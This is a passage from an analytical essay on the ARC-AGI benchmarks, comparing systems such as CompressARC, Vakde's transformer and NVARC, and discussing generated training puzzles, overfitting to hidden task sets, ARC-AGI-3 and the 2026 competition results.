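The first term approximates how many bits about this puzzle the network's input must carry. The second approximates how many more bits are needed to correct the errors in the grids the network produces. Neither term counts the missing answer, so the network can fill it with whatever takes the fewest bits. In one puzzle, the rule colours boxes according to their position. After training, the input held little more than the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching directions with colours.

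CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training tasks. ARC Prize puts its score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%. It had no training corpus that could have covered those tasks, but its developers built a good deal of knowledge into the network. In Chollet's terms, it has almost no experience but substantial priors. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle makes no difference to how the network works, and it has ready-made operations such as shifting by one cell. The developers used the training tasks to guide this design. A standard image network, trained on the same puzzles, one at a time, solved 0.75%.

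Mithil Vakde's system relies less on special design. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it starts from random weights. In December 2025, Vakde, who publishes as mvakde, trained it on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the evaluation tasks with their answers hidden, and ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles written by people, all together. It solved 27.5% of the evaluation tasks (*New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*). *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* presents the improved version of March 2026, which solves 44%, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

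The March version can also use ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Since these include most ARC-AGI-1 tasks, its ARC-AGI-1 score is valid only if the duplicates are excluded. Vakde pointed out this risk in December. Neither version uses a generated corpus, but both still rotate and recolour the puzzles, which Vakde dislikes and hopes to stop doing.

The list arranges these systems by the puzzles they train on. It includes another small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with Liao and Gu's figures.

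| System | Training puzzles (test answers always hidden) | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The test puzzle alone | 20 |
| Vakde's transformer, restricted | The test puzzle alone | 20 |
| HRM, restricted | All the evaluation puzzles | 31 |
| HRM | Training and evaluation puzzles | 40.3 |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles, and others written by people | 44 |

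Two very different designs reach 20% on the public evaluation set when they train only on the puzzle they are solving. About a fifth of the set therefore requires no practice on other puzzles, provided that the developers build in some knowledge of grids. Vakde's transformer gains another 24 points, or 96 tasks, when it learns from many puzzles at once. This gain is again ambiguous, because puzzles written by people can cover a test as well as generated ones can, and Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. Even so, the transformer reaches 44% without a generated corpus, and the network that Zhao and colleagues tested reached 60% before they added RE-ARC.

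Entrants also have a practical reason to train in advance. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes another small network, whose full training takes about 750,000 steps. The competition's time limit allowed only about 15,000 steps, with half as many examples in each, so training from scratch during the competition was not feasible. The network could be trained on public tasks beforehand, but very few of those are as hard as the ones in ARC-AGI-2.

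The case for doing without generated puzzles is much weaker on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC's 4% and Vakde's 7% are far below the scores of systems with large corpora, and generated pairs doubled the score of Zhao and colleagues' network. This could be because training without generated puzzles covers too few of the rules, or because ARC-AGI-2 tasks require more steps, which may be too many for small networks. Sorting the tasks by number of steps would help to separate these explanations. If the systems without a corpus also failed on the one-step tasks, the number of steps could not be the reason.

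## Scores on hidden tasks and the organisers' responses

### The 2024 competition

The 2024 ARC Prize used the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of them. MindsAI scored highest with 55.5%, well short of the target but up from its 33% a year earlier. It could not win a prize because it did not release its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, ahead of Guillermo Barbadillo and an entrant called alijs, who each scored 40%.

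A second leaderboard allowed commercial models and internet access. Chollet and colleagues compared these systems' scores on the semi-private tasks and the public evaluation tasks. They treat a difference of more than ten points as overfitting, meaning that a system fits the tasks its developers could see better than it fits ARC tasks in general. Ryan Greenblatt's system, which prompted GPT-4o to write thousands of programs per task, scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. Akyürek and colleagues' system, which had trained on generated tasks, scored 62.8% and 47.5%. The ARChitects had a similar gap, scoring 72.5% on public tasks and 53.5% on private ones.

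The public tasks are generally easier, as Chollet and colleagues acknowledge when presenting ARC-AGI-2, and a score on only 100 tasks can easily be off by five points. But easier public tasks should have helped Greenblatt's system as well. Entrants could test each new corpus or setting on the public tasks and keep whatever raised the score, which would fit their systems better to the public tasks than to the hidden ones. Test-time fine-tuning may also work less well than program-writing on harder tasks.

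Entrants also learned a little about the private set from their scores. Every competition since 2020 had used the same 100 tasks, and the organisers estimate that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. For example, an entrant might add puzzles about falling objects to their training data, see the score rise by two points and conclude that the hidden set contains such puzzles.

### What the organisers made of generated tasks

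In their January 2025 report on the competition, Chollet and colleagues gave much of the credit to test-time fine-tuning. No system that predicted grids with frozen weights had scored above 11%, which they took as a sign that ordinary deep learning cannot generalize to new tasks. They did not object to generated tasks, and named RE-ARC and BARC's 400,000 puzzles as sources of the additional ARC-like data on which successful fine-tuning "relies heavily". They also repeated that nobody should be able to prepare for an ARC task in advance, but did not reconcile the two statements.

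The organisers' view of fine-tuning as shallow recombination offers a partial answer. If it is right, a bigger corpus helps by supplying more pieces to combine, and the more closely those pieces match the hidden tasks, the less combining the model has to do.

BARC won the 2024 prize for best paper, ahead of Akyürek and colleagues. The paper prizes reward new ideas regardless of score, and the organisers singled out BARC's investigation of why program-writing and grid-predicting models solve different tasks. The award was therefore probably not for its corpus of 400,000 practice puzzles, but judges who considered training on them cheating would be unlikely to have chosen the paper.

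The organisers were more critical of their own benchmark. They cited the leaked scores and the many tasks that brute-force search could solve, and they suspected that the task sets differed in difficulty, which would make comparisons between them unreliable. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to correct these faults.

### The drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

By May 2025 the organisers had tested several older systems on the semi-private sets of both versions. Chollet and colleagues' results include scores for two of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models and for icecuber, which won the 2020 competition.

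| System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| icecuber's 2020 entry | 17.0 | 1.6 |

Icecuber's entry fell almost as steeply as the ARChitects', although it searches through combinations of hand-written operations and doesn't learn from a corpus. The ARChitects' collapse is therefore not clear evidence for the coverage reading, though it is consistent with it, since their training data suited the old rules and the new version replaced them. The remaining scores are also too low to use for ranking the systems, because 2.5% of 120 tasks is only three tasks and the organisers treat anything below 5% as noise.

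The tasks had become harder in several ways. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole with the same shape. In another, the solver must stack shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outlines determines which side. Some tasks contain a key, such as a set of rectangles with holes that shows which colour to give a shape based on its number of holes.

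Longer chains of steps can lower a score sharply without any change in coverage. If a system gets each step right 75% of the time, it solves 56% of two-step tasks (0.75 × 0.75), which matches the ARChitects' score on ARC-AGI-1. For the score to fall to 2.5%, a task would need about 13 such steps. If the older tasks took only one step each, with a 56% success rate, about six steps would be enough. Six is conceivable, but 13 seems too many for puzzles that people finished in 2.7 minutes on average. If 13 is too many, the individual steps must also have become harder, either because the grids hold more objects or because the rules are less familiar.

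People's scores seem to have fallen far less than the machines' on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers paid 407 volunteers to try candidate tasks for it, and 62% of their attempts at the test grids succeeded. That is close to the average person's 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, although the two groups worked under different conditions. Unfamiliar rules could explain why the machines did so much worse if they rely on having seen similar rules in training, but so could long chains of steps if they cannot check their work as they go. To separate these explanations, the organisers would need fresh tasks that are as simple as those of ARC-AGI-1 but follow unfamiliar rules.

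### The 2025 scores and awards

The 2025 competition kept the 85% target but switched to ARC-AGI-2. NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%, according to Chollet and colleagues.

Because the benchmark stayed the same, these scores are easier to compare with the ARChitects' earlier 2.5%. NVARC started from that system and added its large corpus of generated puzzles, so the corpus may explain much of the rise. But NVARC also combined the older design with a small recursive network, and the 2025 entrants had more powerful hardware. The ARChitects replaced their model with one that fills in masked cells and repeatedly revises its output. The organisers report that the team credits its improvement over the old system to architectural changes of this kind.

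In 2025 entrants no longer saw their private scores during the competition. If they had tuned their systems to the leaderboard, their private scores should be lower than their semi-private ones. When other researchers rerun NVARC's system, it averages about 29% on the semi-private tasks, five points above its private score. With 120 tasks in each set, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

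A later ARC-AGI-2 solver, described by Case and Danger (2026) in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It runs an evolutionary search for short programs, guided by hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, about the same share as MindsAI had solved of the private ones. Run together with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone, but the gain over NVARC's usual 29% is only slightly larger than the normal variation between runs. The search program may mostly solve tasks that NVARC solves anyway. If so, a good part of NVARC's score comes from tasks that do not require a corpus.

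In 2025 the first prize for a paper was $50,000, twice the first prize for a score. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Second prize went to SOAR, which fine-tunes a language model on the records of its own searches for programs and solves up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. Third prize went to CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle at a time.

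Two of the three winning papers described small networks with no language pretraining. The organisers clearly wanted to encourage such work, but a network without pretraining can still practise on puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, learns from many public ARC tasks. SOAR produces its own training data as it goes, and the organisers described NVARC's heavy use of synthetic data without criticism.

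### How a hidden set can be overfit

The organisers directed their criticism at commercial models. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the prize, made the argument in a December 2025 post for ARC Prize (2025), and the January 2026 technical report repeats it.

Overfitting used to mean memorising the training examples, which a hidden set exposes because the memorised answers are useless there. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, can adapt what they know to somewhat different tasks. For example, a model that had practised a public task in which objects fall to the bottom of the grid would need only a small adjustment to solve a hidden one in which they fall towards a coloured wall. If every hidden task is this similar to some public task, a model can score well on the whole hidden set and still fail on tasks that differ more.

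Chollet and colleagues believe that this is happening with both versions of ARC, by accident or by design. As evidence, they cite a test in which the organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids as plain arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the colours that ARC's own displays use for those numbers.

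The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. But knowing the colour code is very different from knowing the rules of the hidden tasks, and anyone who had read a few papers about ARC would also know the code. The organisers concede that they do not know how much this familiarity raises the scores. They could partly find out by giving the model the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar notation, with letters instead of numbers and the grids written column by column. A large fall in the score would show that the model relies on the familiar format, but a small fall would not rule out that the rules were already familiar to it.

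ARC-AGI-2 may be especially exposed to this kind of overfitting because of how its designers fixed an earlier problem with comparing scores across sets. They matched the difficulty of the public, semi-private and private sets so closely that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. They did not match the rules behind the tasks, and they removed redundant tasks. But the same organisation selected all three sets on the same principles, and a developer who studies the public tasks learns a lot about what the designers consider a good puzzle.

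The argument applies at least as well to the competition entries. A commercial model may have picked up ARC tasks from the internet by accident, whereas the BARC and NVARC teams deliberately produced many variations on ARC-like tasks. The organisers did not draw this conclusion. ARC Prize's published 2026 submission requirements cover internet access, open code and computing power, but do not limit training data.

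### ARC-AGI-3

In December 2024, Chollet proposed that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, once AI beats a benchmark, people need to try to create a new one. The organisers released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

It replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player has to try actions, watch what happens, work out what counts as winning and plan accordingly. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. The Decoder (2026) reported at the launch that the foundation had published 25 of the games and that every leading model scored below 1%.

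An ARC task presents all its evidence at once, so a developer can generate complete examples of a rule and its results and train a model on them. In the games, the system must first find the evidence, but developers can write programs that generate games as well. ARC Prize (2026) states that the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. This does not address the organisers' own argument, made three months before the launch, that hiding the games is not enough if they resemble the published ones.

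Counting actions measures how efficiently a system learns during the game, which is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a plain score is. But it doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out the experience the system gained in training, and a system that has practised on thousands of similar games should need fewer actions in a new one.

Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% under the organisers' standard test conditions (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Both tests used the same model, so differences in training data cannot explain the 30-point gap.

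### The 2026 scores

The ARC-AGI-2 contest ended with the release of results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

A year earlier, ARC Prize had written that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that solving the tasks as efficiently as people do would still require new ideas. This was a change from the 2024 report, in which the organisers had called the fact that ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten strong evidence that nobody yet knew how to build general AI. They announced the new view before anyone reached 85%, so they did not make it up afterwards to explain away a high score, though a critic might complain that they counted scores as evidence about intelligence only when the scores were low.

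Faisal's account mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than NVARC achieved in 2025 with a model about 50 times larger. Language pretraining can't explain that score, but training on generated puzzles might. The account does not describe what the ARC-AGI-2 winners trained on, but all the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can retrain them without generated tasks and measure the difference.

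Even without that experiment, a score of 91.25% narrows the possibilities more than 53.5% did. If the winning system could solve only tasks whose rules its training data covered, that data must have covered at least 91.25% of a private set that no entrant had seen. If the data covered 80% of the set, the system must have solved at least 56% of the remaining tasks, even with a perfect score on the covered ones. With 50% coverage, the figure is 82.5%. So either the training data included nearly all the rules that ARC's designers had thought were new, or the system can solve many tasks whose rules were not in its training data.
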